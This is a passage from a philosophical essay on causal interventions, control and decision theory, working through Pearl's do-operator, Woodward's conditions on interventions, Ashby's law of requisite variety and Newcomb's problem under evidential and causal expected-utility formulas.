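The only difference is that 0.9 and 0.3 have both become 1. The infected and the uninfected are now equally certain to adore cats, so adoring cats is no evidence of infection.

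The extra variable is useful when we don't know how a value came about. If there is a 50% chance that the hypnotist made this person adore cats, then she has a 95% chance of adoring them if she is infected and a 65% chance if she isn't. Learning that she adores them should raise our probability of infection from 20% to 0.19 / 0.71, or about 27%.

In *Conditioning and Intervening*, Glymour and Meek use this framework to argue that much of the debate between causal and evidential decision theorists is misplaced. They think the disputes are about whether one conditions on an event E or on another event I, an action to bring E about. If Glymour and Meek are right, both sides could accept the rule "condition on what you are supposing" and disagree only about which event one is supposing.

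The statistician Philip Dawid uses a similar variable but refuses to give it a probability. In his example from *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020), a person with a headache is deciding whether to take aspirin. Because the choice is hers, it is a decision variable with no probability distribution, but the headache's duration has a distribution under each choice. Dawid would therefore reject the 50% in the hypnotist example if the hypnotist were calculating it for his own decision.

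Dawid also gives a condition under which we can learn from observations of X and Y what an intervention on X would do to Y. The condition is that Y has the same distribution given X whether X arose naturally or someone imposed it. In the cat example, scratches meet this condition because cat lovers get scratched half the time however they came to love cats, but infection doesn't meet it. Dawid stresses that the condition is often hard to justify.

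### What a real intervention would have to be like

Pearl's procedure applies even if nothing could carry out the intervention. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, the philosopher of science James Woodward instead gives conditions for an actual or possible process to count as an intervention. The conditions always concern two variables, the one the process changes and another it might affect through the first. In a trial of whether a drug (X) causes recovery (Y), for example, the process (I) is the doctors' giving patients the drug.

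1. I must be the only cause of X. This excludes a trial where some patients buy the drug for themselves. If mostly rich patients do so, taking the drug is still evidence of being rich, and money may help people to recover in other ways.
2. I must not directly cause Y by a route that bypasses X. This excludes the placebo effect, where patients improve because a doctor has given them something, even if the drug does nothing.
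3. I must not itself result from something that affects Y by a route that bypasses X. This excludes doctors who give the drug to the patients who already look healthiest.
4. I must leave Y's other causes as they were, apart from any on the path from I through X to Y. This excludes doctors who take patients off an older medicine to make room for the new one. (There is some overlap with the second condition.)

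A randomised trial is an attempt to meet these conditions. A coin toss decides who gets the drug, so education and health insurance, which normally affect who takes it, no longer do. The toss alone doesn't deal with the placebo effect, so the other patients get a dummy pill.

Because the conditions depend on Y, the same process can be an intervention with respect to one variable but not another. For example, handing out pills with a strong placebo effect fails the second condition if Y is recovery, but may pass it if Y is the amount of the drug in the blood.

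Woodward's conditions also avoid a circularity in Pearl's definition. Pearl requires an intervention on X to leave intact the mechanism that connects X to its effects, which is awkward if the intervention is meant to reveal whether X affects Y at all. Woodward's conditions refer to other causal facts, but not to whether X affects Y. He concedes that they are still thoroughly causal, so they cannot define causation in non-causal terms.

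Some interventions are easy to write down but may be impossible to carry out. We can change the moon's gravitational pull in Newton's equations and calculate the resulting tides. But any physical process that moved the moon, such as bringing another massive body near it, might also affect the tides directly, which would violate the second condition. Woodward thinks we can still say that the moon causes the tides, because we can use Newton's theory to work out what would happen if something changed the moon's pull without affecting the tides in any other way.

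### Having an effect, setting a variable and doing something oneself

People also use "intervene" more loosely, as when *Intervention* counts a decision as intervening because it has an effect on the world. In that sense, an infected person who strokes a cat because of her infection intervenes, since the cat purrs as a result. Having an effect is a much weaker requirement than Pearl's or Woodward's, because her infection is still a cause of what she did and the arrow from T remains.

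Setting a variable in a model also differs from taking an action. Suppose that studying guarantees passing the test, and passing guarantees a prize. The textbook lists three ways to set the prize variable to "yes" in the model. One can set it directly ("as if by the power of God"), set the test result to "pass", or set the student's behaviour to "study". Pearl's procedure allows all three, but the textbook calls only the last an "intervention", because it is the only one the student can do.

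A person's free act is not always an intervention in the strict sense. Peter Menzies and Huw Price built a theory of causation on something close to the assumption that it is. They held that A causes B just in case bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. Woodward replies with the example of a barometer. An experimenter might look up the air pressure and freely decide to set the needle to match it. The needle's position would then still be correlated with storms, although it doesn't cause them. Her act is free, but it fails the third condition because the air pressure influenced it. So an ordinary choice may or may not meet the strict definition, and an intervention need not be anyone's act.

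### Fixing a variable and shifting its probabilities

The hypnotist fixes people's feelings about cats, but most attempts to influence anything are weaker. Suppose a cat charity runs an advertising campaign that raises the chance of adoring cats from 90% to 95% among infected people and from 30% to 50% among everyone else. The campaign has no effect on the infection rate, which stays at 20%. But it raises the share of people who adore cats from 42% to 59%, which raises the overall chance of a scratch from about 27% to about 34%.

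After the campaign, however, adoring cats is still evidence of infection:

$$P(T \mid A) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.95}{0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.19}{0.59} \approx 0.32.$$

The figure is lower than 43%, because more people now adore cats for reasons unrelated to infection, but it is above 20%. The arrow from T to A is weaker but remains. Researchers often call interventions like the campaign *soft* and interventions like the hypnotist's *hard*. Formally, a hard intervention deletes the factor $P(x \mid pa_X)$ and sets X to a single value, while a soft one replaces the factor with a new one, $P^*(x \mid pa_X)$, which may still depend on X's parents. The campaign fails Woodward's first condition because infection is still a cause of adoring cats.

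An intervention breaks the evidential link by stopping the usual causes from making a difference, and it can do this without making the result certain. If the hypnotist tosses a coin for each person and makes her adore cats on heads and not on tails, nobody can say in advance whether a given person will adore cats. But infected and uninfected people now have the same 50% chance, so P(T | A) is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2.

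### Setting a variable and betting on it

All these definitions use causal terms, so some researchers have tried to derive causes from decisions instead. Heckerman and Shachter, in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, point out that one needs to understand cause and effect to tell whether an intervention is "atomic", so they define both notions from the elements of a decision problem. Halpern and Piermont show that if someone's preferences among interventions satisfy certain axioms, one can infer her causal model, probabilities and utilities from those preferences. Schenone starts from preferences among bets that follow an intervention.

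In the cat example, suppose a ticket pays \$1 if a certain person is infected. Someone who knows only the overall infection rate should pay up to 20 cents for it. Now suppose the seller agrees to refund the price if the person turns out not to adore cats. The ticket is then worth about 43 cents, because the sale stands only if she adores cats, which is evidence that she is infected. This value, in dollars, is P(T | A). But if the buyer first has the hypnotist make her adore cats, the ticket is worth 20 cents again, and this value is P(T | do(A)).

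In Schenone's model, the decision maker's policy sets some variables, and she can bet only on the rest. If her policy is to make someone adore cats, she can bet on infection or scratches but not on whether the person adores cats, because her policy already determines that.

One variable then counts as a direct cause of another if setting the first can change the decision maker's preferences among bets on the second while her policy holds everything else fixed. Infection makes scratches more likely by making people adore cats. But once the policy has fixed a person's feelings about cats, changing whether that person is infected doesn't change the decision maker's preferences among bets on scratches, so there is no direct arrow from infection to scratches.

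Schenone assumes that the decision maker maximises expected utility under every policy and that her model leaves out no common causes. He then adds three axioms about how her causal views should fit her bets:

- In any group of variables, at least one has no direct cause within the group. This rules out loops.
- Direct causes are the closest sources of information. However many of a variable's direct causes she has already observed or set, she would pay something to learn the rest before betting on it.
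- If neither of two variables directly causes the other, then once she knows the direct causes of both, she would pay nothing to learn one before betting on the other. For example, if infection also causes headaches, someone who knows whether a person is infected shouldn't pay to find out whether she adores cats before betting on her headaches.

Given the background assumptions, Schenone proves that preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when some causal graph represents them, and that there is only one such graph, the one his definition of direct cause produces. His theory takes setting a variable as its starting point, so it explains causes in terms of interventions but does not explain what makes something an intervention.

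A fourth axiom connects the bets to Pearl's do-operator. It requires that once the decision maker knows the values of all of a variable's direct causes, her bets on that variable should not depend on whether she observed those values or set them. With this axiom, her probabilities after a policy are exactly Pearl's, and she can calculate them from observations without carrying out the policy. The axiom has the same role as Pearl's instruction to leave every other equation unchanged.

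Schenone offers the axioms as standards for a statistical model and does not claim that people follow them. The fourth axiom is the easiest to doubt in a particular case. People who have loved cats since childhood may know when a cat wants to be left alone, while people who have just been hypnotised into loving them may not. A decision maker who believes this should expect more than 50% of the hypnotised cat lovers to get scratched. She would have to add experience with cats to her model before using the figures for ordinary cat lovers to predict the effect of the hypnosis.

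## How intervening differs from controlling the outcome

An intervention sets one variable, but the outcome also depends on the rest of the world. A hypnotist can make someone adore cats but cannot guarantee either that she will get scratched or that she won't. Control, in the ordinary sense, means getting the results you want. A driver controls a car because it turns left and stops when she wants it to.

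People easily confuse intervening with controlling the outcome because someone who intervenes does control the act itself. *Intervention* describes an intervention as "being in control of a variable by being able to set its value". Ann controls whether she bets in this sense, but that doesn't establish that she also controls what she gets.

### Influence, forcing and steering

Write f(a, s) for the outcome of act *a* in state *s*, and *T* for the agent's target, the set of outcomes that she would count as a success. Influence, in this notation, means that f(a, s) ≠ f(a′, s) for some *s*, *a* and *a*′. Two other relations bring in the target:

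- *Forcing*: one act gives the target in every state. There is an *a* such that, for every *s*, f(a, s) is in *T*.
- *Steering*: every state has an act that gives the target. For every *s*, there is an *a* such that f(a, s) is in *T*.

(If we are asking about one particular result, such as winning, the outcome in the definition of influence is just whether that result occurs.)

Forcing and steering differ only in the order of "there is an *a*" and "for every *s*". An agent who can force a result doesn't need to know the state, because the same act works in all of them. If she can only steer, the right act depends on the state, so she has to know which state she is in.

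An agent can force a result without controlling it. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, contrasts someone who falls out of a helicopter with a hiker who reaches a junction. The falling person will hit the ground whatever she does, so by the definition above each of her acts forces that result. The hiker's beliefs and desires affect which way she goes. To have full control over a result, an agent must be able to avoid it as well as bring it about.

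In the textbook's example, studying guarantees passing, passing guarantees a prize, and there is no prize without studying. The student can therefore guarantee the prize by studying or prevent it by partying. She has complete control over the prize variable, even though she doesn't set it directly.

Ann's bet on heads is different. Her act influences the outcome in both columns. She can force one result, not losing money, by staying out. But she can't force a win or steer to one, because nothing she does wins a dollar if the coin lands tails. Now suppose her friend lets her call either side. Each state then has a winning call, so Ann could steer to a win if she knew how the coin would land, though she still can't force one.

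In Newcomb's problem, the agent has complete control over the \$1,000. Whatever the predictor forecast, she gets it if she takes both boxes and doesn't if she takes only the opaque box. But she has no influence over whether she gets the \$1,000,000, because she gets it with either act if it is in the opaque box and with neither if it isn't.

| Result | Influence? | Can she force it? | Can she steer towards it? |
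|---|---|---|---|
| The prize for passing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Winning a dollar, if Ann can only bet on heads | Yes | No | No |
| Not losing a dollar on that bet | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Winning a dollar, if Ann can call either side | Yes | No | Yes |
| The \$1,000 in Newcomb's problem | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The \$1,000,000 in Newcomb's problem | No | No | No |

### What Ann gains by looking first

Go back to the bet on heads alone. If Ann decides blind, betting and staying out are each worth 0. Suppose her friend now lets her see the coin before she decides. She can follow a policy, a rule that picks an act for each state, and there are four of these:

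| | Heads | Tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always bet | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Never bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bet only on heads | +1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bet only on tails | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |

Betting only on heads is worth ½(+1) + ½(0) = 0.5. It is also at least as good as every other policy in both columns, so Ann could choose it without knowing that the coin is fair. A blind agent can follow only the first two policies, because the others require her to act differently in different states.

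The look is therefore worth up to 50 cents to Ann, although it changes neither the coin nor any payoff. A less reliable look is worth less. If a signal tells her which side is up and is right with probability *r*, where *r* is at least one half, then betting only when it indicates heads is worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2}r(+1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-r)(-1) = r - \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

At *r* = 0.8 that is 0.3, and at *r* = 0.5, when the signal is no better than a guess, it is nothing.

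Information can let an agent control an outcome that her acts already influence, but it can't create that influence. If Ann can call either side, seeing the coin lets her win every time. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who looked inside the opaque box would know whether she was about to get the million, but neither of her acts would put it there or take it away.

### Feedback

A thermostat works like Ann's policy of betting only on heads. Suppose an unheated room would be 10°C on a cold night and 20°C on a mild one, the heater adds 10 degrees, and the householder wants the room at 20°C.

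| | Cold night | Mild night |
|---|---|---|
| Heater on | 20°C | 30°C |
| Heater off | 10°C | 20°C |

Neither setting gives 20°C on both kinds of night. A device that turns the heater on when it is cold and off when it is mild gives 20°C every time. Its success depends on an arrow from the weather to the heater:

weather → heater → room temperature

weather → room temperature

An intervention that fixes the heater deletes that arrow. After do(heater = on), the room is at 20°C on cold nights and 30°C on mild ones. After do(heater = off), it is at 10°C on cold nights and 20°C on mild ones. Either way, the householder has lost control of the temperature, because the heater no longer responds to the weather. Control by feedback requires the act to depend on the state, and a hard intervention removes that dependence.

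Good control can also hide an influence from anyone who only observes. Someone who recorded the house for a year would find the heater on during some nights and off during others, and the room at 20°C on all of them. The heater's setting would have no correlation with the room's temperature, even though changing the setting on any night would change the temperature by 10 degrees. This is the reverse of the ice cream and drownings example, where two things are correlated but neither causes the other.

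The example is simplified, because most thermostats respond to the temperature of the room, not the weather. They can't hold the room perfectly steady, because they don't react until it has already cooled a little. The room and the heater also seem to form a loop, since each affects the other. Causal graphs don't allow loops, but we can remove this one by giving each variable a time, so that the room's temperature at 8:00 affects the heater at 8:00, which affects the room's temperature at 8:10.

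### Pearl's conditional plans

Pearl's framework can represent an intervention that keeps the act responsive. The textbook *Causal Inference in Statistics* gives the example of a doctor who administers a drug only to patients whose temperature is above a certain level. Write *Z* for the temperature, *X* for whether the patient gets the drug and *Y* for recovery. Instead of setting *X* to one value for everybody, the doctor sets it by a rule *g*, written do(X = g(Z)). This deletes the arrows from whatever normally decides who takes the drug, such as wealth or worry, and adds an arrow that runs from temperature to drug according to the rule. The effect on recovery is

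$$P(Y = y \mid do(X = g(Z))) = \sum_z P(Y = y \mid do(X = g(z)), Z = z)\, P(Z = z).$$

The formula calculates what share of patients at each temperature would recover if all of them got what the rule prescribes, then averages over the temperatures. The last factor is the ordinary distribution of temperatures because the doctor measures each patient's temperature before giving the drug, so the drug can't have changed it.

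Suppose, using made-up numbers, 40% of patients have a high fever. The drug raises these patients' chance of recovery from 50% to 80%, but its side effects lower the other patients' chance from 90% to 70%.

| Plan | Share who recover |
|---|---|
| Drug for everyone | 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 74% |
| Drug for no one | 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 74% |
| Drug only for high fever | 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 86% |

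The two unconditional interventions tie, like Ann's two blind options. The conditional plan does better because it matches the drug to the patient.

A person can both intervene and have control by following a conditional plan. The doctor intervenes by choosing the rule, which she sets independently of the usual causes of drug-taking. She gains control because whether the patient gets the drug then depends on the fever. A plan can also be random, giving the drug with a certain probability at each temperature. *A Calculus for Stochastic Interventions* (Correa and Bareinboim, 2020) argues that many practical settings require conditional or random policies like these, which the simple operation do(X = x) can't represent.

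The formula works for a single round. *Identifying conditional plans* (2006), a post on the blog *Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice*, points out that the formula assumes the act does not change the measurement. Suppose the doctor takes each patient's temperature every morning and the drug lowers fevers. Tuesday's temperatures then depend partly on what she did on Monday, so she can't use the distribution of temperatures she would have seen without treatment. Repeated feedback always has this problem, because the heater changes the reading that will control it ten minutes later. The solution is again to give each day, or each ten-minute interval, its own variables.

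### How many responses control requires

An agent who knows the state still can't fully control the outcome if it has too few acts to choose from. W. Ross Ashby, one of the founders of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), called this limit the *law of requisite variety*. In the simplest case, there are *d* possible disturbances and *r* possible responses, and under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. However the agent matches responses to disturbances, there will be at least *d*/*r* different possible outcomes.

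The proof is short. A given outcome can occur at most once under each response, so with *r* responses it can take care of at most *r* disturbances. To cover all *d* of them, the agent needs at least *d*/*r* outcomes. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

$$V_{\text{outcome}} \geq V_{\text{disturbance}} - V_{\text{response}},$$

where each *V* is the logarithm of the number of possibilities.

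Suppose the weather would leave an unheated room at 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25°C. If the heater can only be off or add 15 degrees, the best strategy is to run it on the three coldest kinds of day, which leaves the room at 15, 20 or 25°C. That is three possible temperatures, the original six divided by the heater's two settings. A heater that can add 0, 10 or 20 degrees can reduce the possible temperatures to two, 20 and 25°C. Keeping the room at 20°C all the time takes six settings, one of which cools it by 5 degrees.

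An agent who fixes her act in advance has only one response, so all six temperatures still affect the outcome. Varying the heater at random wouldn't help either. Her responses have to track the disturbances, so she needs both a range of acts and information about the state.

The law gives a minimum that the agent may be unable to reach. Newcomb's problem has two states and two acts, so the agent could get the million every time if only these numbers mattered. She can't, because neither act changes what is in the opaque box.

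Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls Ashby's law "a limited tautology" and warns that treating it as an empirical truth may lead designers to overlook options. The counting argument is mathematical and applies only when its assumption holds. Insulation is one way to make the assumption fail. In a well-insulated room, outdoor temperatures that used to produce six different indoor temperatures might produce only two, even without a heater. An engineer who thought that only more heater settings could steady the temperature would overlook insulation.

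### Matching an intention

Ashby's law applies to anything that regulates something else. In *The contours of control*, the philosopher Shepherd (2013) asks what it takes for an agent to control her own behaviour. His basic idea is that an agent exercises control by making her behaviour match the content of an intention, and he takes an intention to be a plan.

Behaviour that matches an intention isn't enough for control, as Shepherd shows with a hopeless baseball player called Frankie. A film has convinced Frankie that he only needs to believe in himself. He shuts his eyes, intends to hit a home run, swings and hits one. His behaviour matches his intention, and the intention helped to cause it, but he has almost no control over whether he hits home runs. If the ball had come in an inch higher or a little faster, he would have missed.

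Shepherd therefore measures an agent's control by her success rate across a large and well-chosen set of circumstances in which she has a given intention and tries to carry it out. In his example, Bill aims at a bullseye in 100 circumstances. He hits it 11 times and lands within five inches of it 82 times, so his degree of control is 0.11 for hitting the bullseye and 0.82 for getting within five inches.

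The figure depends on which circumstances one includes. An amateur darts player may do well in his own pub with his own darts and much worse elsewhere, while a professional does well almost anywhere. Shepherd also separates circumstances where a fear or desire interferes from those where none does. He describes a basketball player, Nic, who makes 91% of his free throws but keeps missing when the game depends on them. Nic has more control when calm than under pressure, and neither level is his "real" degree of control.

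In the decision table, the success rate of an agent who follows a rule *g* is the total probability of the states in which f(g(s), s) is in *T*. An agent who can force the target has a success rate of 1, and so does an agent who can steer towards it and knows the state.

However, a success rate means little without something to compare it with. Suppose Ann can call either side of a coin but can't see it. She will win half the time whether she is trying to win or lose, so her success rate alone would overstate her control. If she can see the coin, she will win every time she tries to win and never when she tries to lose. The gap between her rate of winning when she tries to win and her rate when she tries to lose is a better measure of control than either rate alone. When she can't see the coin, that gap is zero. Her call still determines whether she wins, given how the coin landed, so she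 influences the result without controlling it.

### Interventions without control, and control without interventions

In *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, Schwarz gives an example of an intervention over which the agent has no control. He imagines a version of Newcomb's problem in which an agent's general disposition usually causes her choice, but random electromagnetic fluctuations in her muscles can also make her take one box. Suppose that half of all agents are disposed to take one box and that the predictor detects these dispositions perfectly. An agent who takes one box because of her disposition will always find the million, but one who takes it because her muscles twitched will find the million only half the time, since the twitch had nothing to do with her disposition.

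The twitch is an intervention in the technical sense, like the finger on the barometer's needle, but it isn't something the agent does. Schwarz supposes that the fluctuations occur regardless of what she believes or wants.

Schwarz uses the case to argue against Glymour and Meek's proposal that causal decision theorists condition on an intervention. If the only available interventions are twitches, an agent who followed the proposal would evaluate one-boxing by asking what to expect if her muscles twitched. This may give the right probability for the million, but it could go wrong if, for example, such twitches were an early symptom of a serious disease. Conditioning on a twitch would then count the disease against one-boxing, even though deliberately taking one box is not a symptom of the disease.

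The thermostat controls the temperature without intervention. Once it is running, the temperature fully determines whether the heater is on, and nothing outside sets the heater independently of its usual cause. The engineer who installed the thermostat did intervene, by choosing its rule. A robot can also have control without intervention when its sensors and program determine everything it does. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that turns whenever it bumps into a wall can cover the whole floor wherever the furniture is, and it would do worse if something kept overriding its sensors. Schwarz points out that robots face decisions too, and a robot's disposition can fully determine its choice, which leaves no room for an intervention, in the technical sense, on that choice.

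A person can have complete control over a variable without intervening on it in the strict sense. In Woodward's example, an experimenter does this by setting a barometer's needle to match the air pressure.

Some events involve neither control nor intervention. Shepherd discusses a case in which a philosopher intends to knock over a glass to distract a commentator. The intention upsets him so much that his hand shakes and knocks the glass over. His intention caused the shaking, so unlike the muscle fluctuations, the shaking wasn't independent of its causes and doesn't count as an intervention. He didn't control the result either, even though he intended it. According to Shepherd, control requires the result to come about by a route that normally accounts for the agent's successes, and a shaking hand is rarely how people succeed in knocking over a glass.

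### What an agent settles directly

If choosing is setting a variable, we need to know which variable the agent sets. It could be a result (crossing a river), a bodily movement (stepping into the water), or a decision (deciding to cross). Philosophers have written little about this. *Options as mentalia* (2026) notes that theories of choice usually start from a well-defined set of options and don't ask what makes something an option.

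Treating results as options causes trouble when the agent isn't sure she can bring them about. Schwarz quotes an example from the philosopher Brian Hedden. Jane, a hiker, comes to a raging creek. She is able to ford it, and fording it has a higher expected utility than heading upstream or turning back. But the water is fast and up to mid-thigh, and she seriously doubts whether she can get across. Hedden thinks she ought not to ford it.

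Suppose getting across the creek is worth 10 to Jane, being swept away is worth −100 and turning back is worth 0, and she gives herself a 70% chance of getting across if she tries. If a row of her table is "ford the creek", its value is 10, because supposing that she fords the creek rules out her being swept away. If the row is "try to ford the creek", its value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−100) = −23, so she should turn back. Fording belongs in a cell of the table, as an outcome, because she can influence whether it happens but can't force it.

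Bodily movements raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Schwarz says he is nearly, but not completely, certain that he can raise his arms, since his muscles might just have stopped working. If raising his arms were one of his options, supposing that he took it would rule out that he is paralysed. His wish not to be paralysed would then count as a reason to raise his arms, which is absurd.

In *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, Hedden (2012) concludes that theories of practical rationality should evaluate decisions, not ordinary non-mental actions. For example, Jane can decide to ford a creek whether or not she would make it across. On this view, an agent directly sets only her decisions, and even the movement of her legs is an outcome.

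Schwarz thinks this is on the right track but doubts that decisions, as we normally describe them, can play this role. He borrows Richard Jeffrey's example of a marksman who adjusts his aim to the wind and the quality of his rifle. The marksman has voluntary control over thousands of slightly different ways of holding the rifle. The description "he decides to hit the target" doesn't distinguish between them. A description of the exact forces in his joints would, but he doesn't know what those forces are. If he were offered a prize for deciding on one exact combination of forces, he wouldn't be irrational for failing to win it.

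People don't have perfect knowledge of their decisions or perfect control over them, either. A person can be unsure what she has decided, or whether she has the willpower to decide it. Hedden argues that which decisions an agent can make doesn't depend on outside facts she may be unaware of. Schwarz replies that it does, because a demon could be watching her brain, ready to strike her down if she is about to decide to turn left.

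A robot can illustrate Schwarz's own proposal. Suppose the robot's program can send an electrical signal that normally makes it move left. The program represents the signal with a label, *X*, that doesn't describe the signal or its effects. The robot then learns what tends to follow *X*. It might give *X* an 80% chance of moving it left and a 20% chance of leaving it in place, and change these to 50% each when the floor is likely to be slippery. The robot's options are labels like *X*, and moving left is only a possible result of choosing one. Schwarz suggests that people have something similar. Their beliefs and desires produce an inner "control state", which produces movements or plans, and they learn from experience what each such state tends to lead to.

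He admits that his model has to exclude demons, so he restricts decision theory to cases where the agent has full control over her control states, and choosing one always brings it about. He also thinks that everyday descriptions of acts are usually harmless. Ann can treat betting as an option because the chance that she will lose her voice before accepting the bet is too small to matter, but Jane can't treat fording the creek that way.

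### Control in degrees

One might object that intervention and control differ only in degree. *Intervention* suggests that control comes in degrees, and that an agent has less of it over her physiology than over what she does at a particular moment. On this view, she has nearly complete control over her act, a good deal over results close to it, and less over more distant ones.

This fits many ordinary cases. Studying instead of partying raises the student's chance of passing from 20% to 90%, a gap of 70 percentage points, so she has substantial but incomplete control over passing. The gap is 100 points for the prize in the simpler example and zero for a blind call on a coin. But a single scale doesn't fit the muscle twitch, which sets the act without giving the agent any control, or the thermostat, which provides excellent control without any intervention on the heater.

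Newcomb's problem shows that even the measured degree of control depends on what we hold fixed. If the predictor is right 90% of the time about both kinds of agent, 90% of those who take one box get the million, compared with 10% of those who take both. If we measure control by the gap between these rates, agents seem to have a lot of control over whether they get the million. But most of the one-boxers faced a full box and most of the two-boxers an empty one, so the two groups weren't choosing in the same states. By contrast, when we compared Ann's success at winning with her success at losing, we used the same fair coin for both.

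If we also give the full box the same probability here whichever act the agent chooses, the gap disappears. A one-boxer who claims that agents can control a past prediction will reject this comparison and want that probability to vary with the act.

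## Expected utility when the act is an intervention

Someone who wants the probability of a full box to vary with the act will calculate expected utility with different probabilities from someone who doesn't.

### Four formulas

Here *a* stands for an act, *o* for an outcome, *P* for the agent's probabilities and *U* for her utilities. An outcome includes everything she cares about, such as the drawbacks or pleasure of the act itself.

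Evidential decision theory uses Richard Jeffrey's formula, in which each outcome has its probability conditional on the act:

$$EU_{\text{Jeffrey}}(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, U(o).$$

This holds fixed only what the agent already knows. Anything else correlated with the act, including the act's causes, can have a different probability for each act. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern quotes the philosopher David Papineau, who thinks the rule hardly needs justification, since everybody wants it to be probable that they will get what they want.

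In the same notation, Gibbard and Harper's formula is

$$EU_{\text{GH}}(a) = \sum_o P(a\ \square\!\!\rightarrow o)\, U(o).$$

The expected utility formula holds fixed whatever would be the same under every act, if "would" is read in the non-backtracking way. The philosopher Ellery Eells complained that such a formula can give the right answer for the wrong reason. For example, the statistician R. A. Fisher once considered the hypothesis that a gene causes people both to smoke and to get lung cancer, and that smoking itself is harmless. If that were true, someone who enjoyed smoking could reason that smoking wouldn't change her genes. Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, agrees with Eells that her reason would be a fact about causes. Most people have no view about the correct theory of "would", and they don't need one to see the point about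 genes.

Lewis's and Skyrms's theories average over dependency hypotheses, written *K*:

$$EU_{\text{LS}}(a) = \sum_K P(K) \sum_o P(o \mid a, K)\, U(o).$$

The formula holds the probabilities of the hypotheses fixed, so being evidence for a favourable hypothesis does not raise an act's expected utility. Within each hypothesis, the formula conditions on the act, just as Jeffrey's does.

Pearl's formula puts the do-operator in place of conditioning:

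$$EU_{\text{Pearl}}(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid do(a))\, U(o).$$

When an act is treated as an intervention, the expected utility calculation holds fixed the act's causes, everything else the act doesn't affect, and the mechanisms by which the act has its effects. This assumes that performing an act is like deleting the arrows into it in a causal graph. *Decision making, symmetry and structure* (Johnston, Ong and Williamson, 2025) examines what could justify that assumption. It starts with models that give only the probability of each outcome after each action, then looks for further assumptions, mainly about symmetry, under which it would be correct to treat the actions as interventions.

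All four formulas give the same value for studying, provided that the student's studying and her passing have no common cause.

### Newcomb's problem under each formula

Suppose the predictor is right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers, and that a dollar is always worth one unit of utility. By Jeffrey's formula,

$$EU(\text{one box}) = 0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.01 \times 0 = 990{,}000,$$

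$$EU(\text{two boxes}) = 0.99 \times 1{,}000 + 0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 = 11{,}000.$$

In the other three formulas, the million has the same probability under both acts. If that probability is *q*, then

$$EU(\text{one box}) = 1{,}000{,}000\,q,$$

$$EU(\text{two boxes}) = 1{,}001{,}000\,q + 1{,}000(1-q) = 1{,}000{,}000\,q + 1{,}000.$$

Two boxes are worth \$1,000 more for every value of *q*.

The three formulas reach *q* by different routes. In Gibbard and Harper's, "if I were to take one box, I would get a million" is true exactly when the million is there. In Lewis's, there are two hypotheses, a full box and an empty one, with probabilities *q* and 1 − *q*. In Pearl's, one deletes the arrow from character to act and averages over the possible characters. For example, suppose that half of all agents have a one-boxing character, that everyone acts in character, and that the predictor reads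 99% of characters correctly. Then

$$P(\text{million} \mid do(\text{one box})) = 0.5 \times 0.99 + 0.5 \times 0.01 = 0.5,$$

and the same sum gives 0.5 for do(two boxes).

Any view the agent has about what she will do affects *q*. Let *r* be her probability that she will take one box. Then *q* = 0.99*r* + 0.01(1 − *r*). At *r* = 0.9, taking one box is worth \$892,000 and taking both is worth \$893,000. At *r* = 0.1, the values are \$108,000 and \$109,000. If she is certain that she will take both boxes, *q* is 0.01 and taking both is worth \$11,000, as it is by Jeffrey's formula. So the two sides can agree about what a committed two-boxer should expect to get, but they disagree about the value of taking one box instead, which is \$990,000 by Jeffrey's formula and \$10,000 by the others.

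Conditioning favours one-boxing even if the predictor is much worse than this. With accuracy *x*, one box is worth 1,000,000*x* and two boxes are worth 1,000,000(1 − *x*) + 1,000. These are equal when

$$2{,}000{,}000\,x = 1{,}001{,}000, \quad \text{so} \quad x = 0.5005.$$

When we condition on the act, one box is worth more than two if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. At 50.1% accuracy, one box is worth \$501,000 and two are worth \$500,000. The threshold is low because the transparent box holds only \$1,000, which is the value of a 0.1 percentage point rise in the probability of a million. Conditioning therefore favours one box whenever one-boxing makes the million more than 0.1 points likelier than two-boxing does. If the transparent box held \$500,000, the predictor would have to be right more than 75% of the time.

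### One rule for both camps

Glymour and Meek think one-boxers and two-boxers can both use Jeffrey's formula, and differ only over what happens when someone decides. In a passage Stern quotes, they say that the two theories share their normative principles and have "a substantive difference about the causal processes at work" in a decision. The causal decision theorist thinks that an intervention occurs when someone decides, and the evidential decision theorist thinks that none does. Others, including Hitchcock in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, have since built on their proposal.

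To see how it works, add an intervention variable *I* to the graph of Newcomb's problem:

I → act ← character → prediction

*I* works as it did in the cat example, with the settings "off", "set one box" and "set two boxes". An evidential decision theorist conditions on the act. A causal decision theorist conditions on the intervention:

$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid I = \text{set } a)\, U(o).$$

This is Jeffrey's formula conditioned on a different event, since *I* is an ordinary variable with its own probabilities, although the formula looks like Pearl's.

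The two-boxing result then follows from an assumption called the *Causal Markov Condition*. It says that once we know a variable's direct causes, the variable is probabilistically independent of everything it doesn't affect. The intervention has no causes in the graph, so it is independent of everything it doesn't affect, including the agent's character and the prediction. The probability of the million given an intervention to take one box is therefore *q*, and so is its probability given an intervention to take both. (This assumes that the agent has no evidence about the effects of her own choice, as she would in an exotic choice.)

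If this is right, the remaining question is whether the agent in front of the boxes is intervening.

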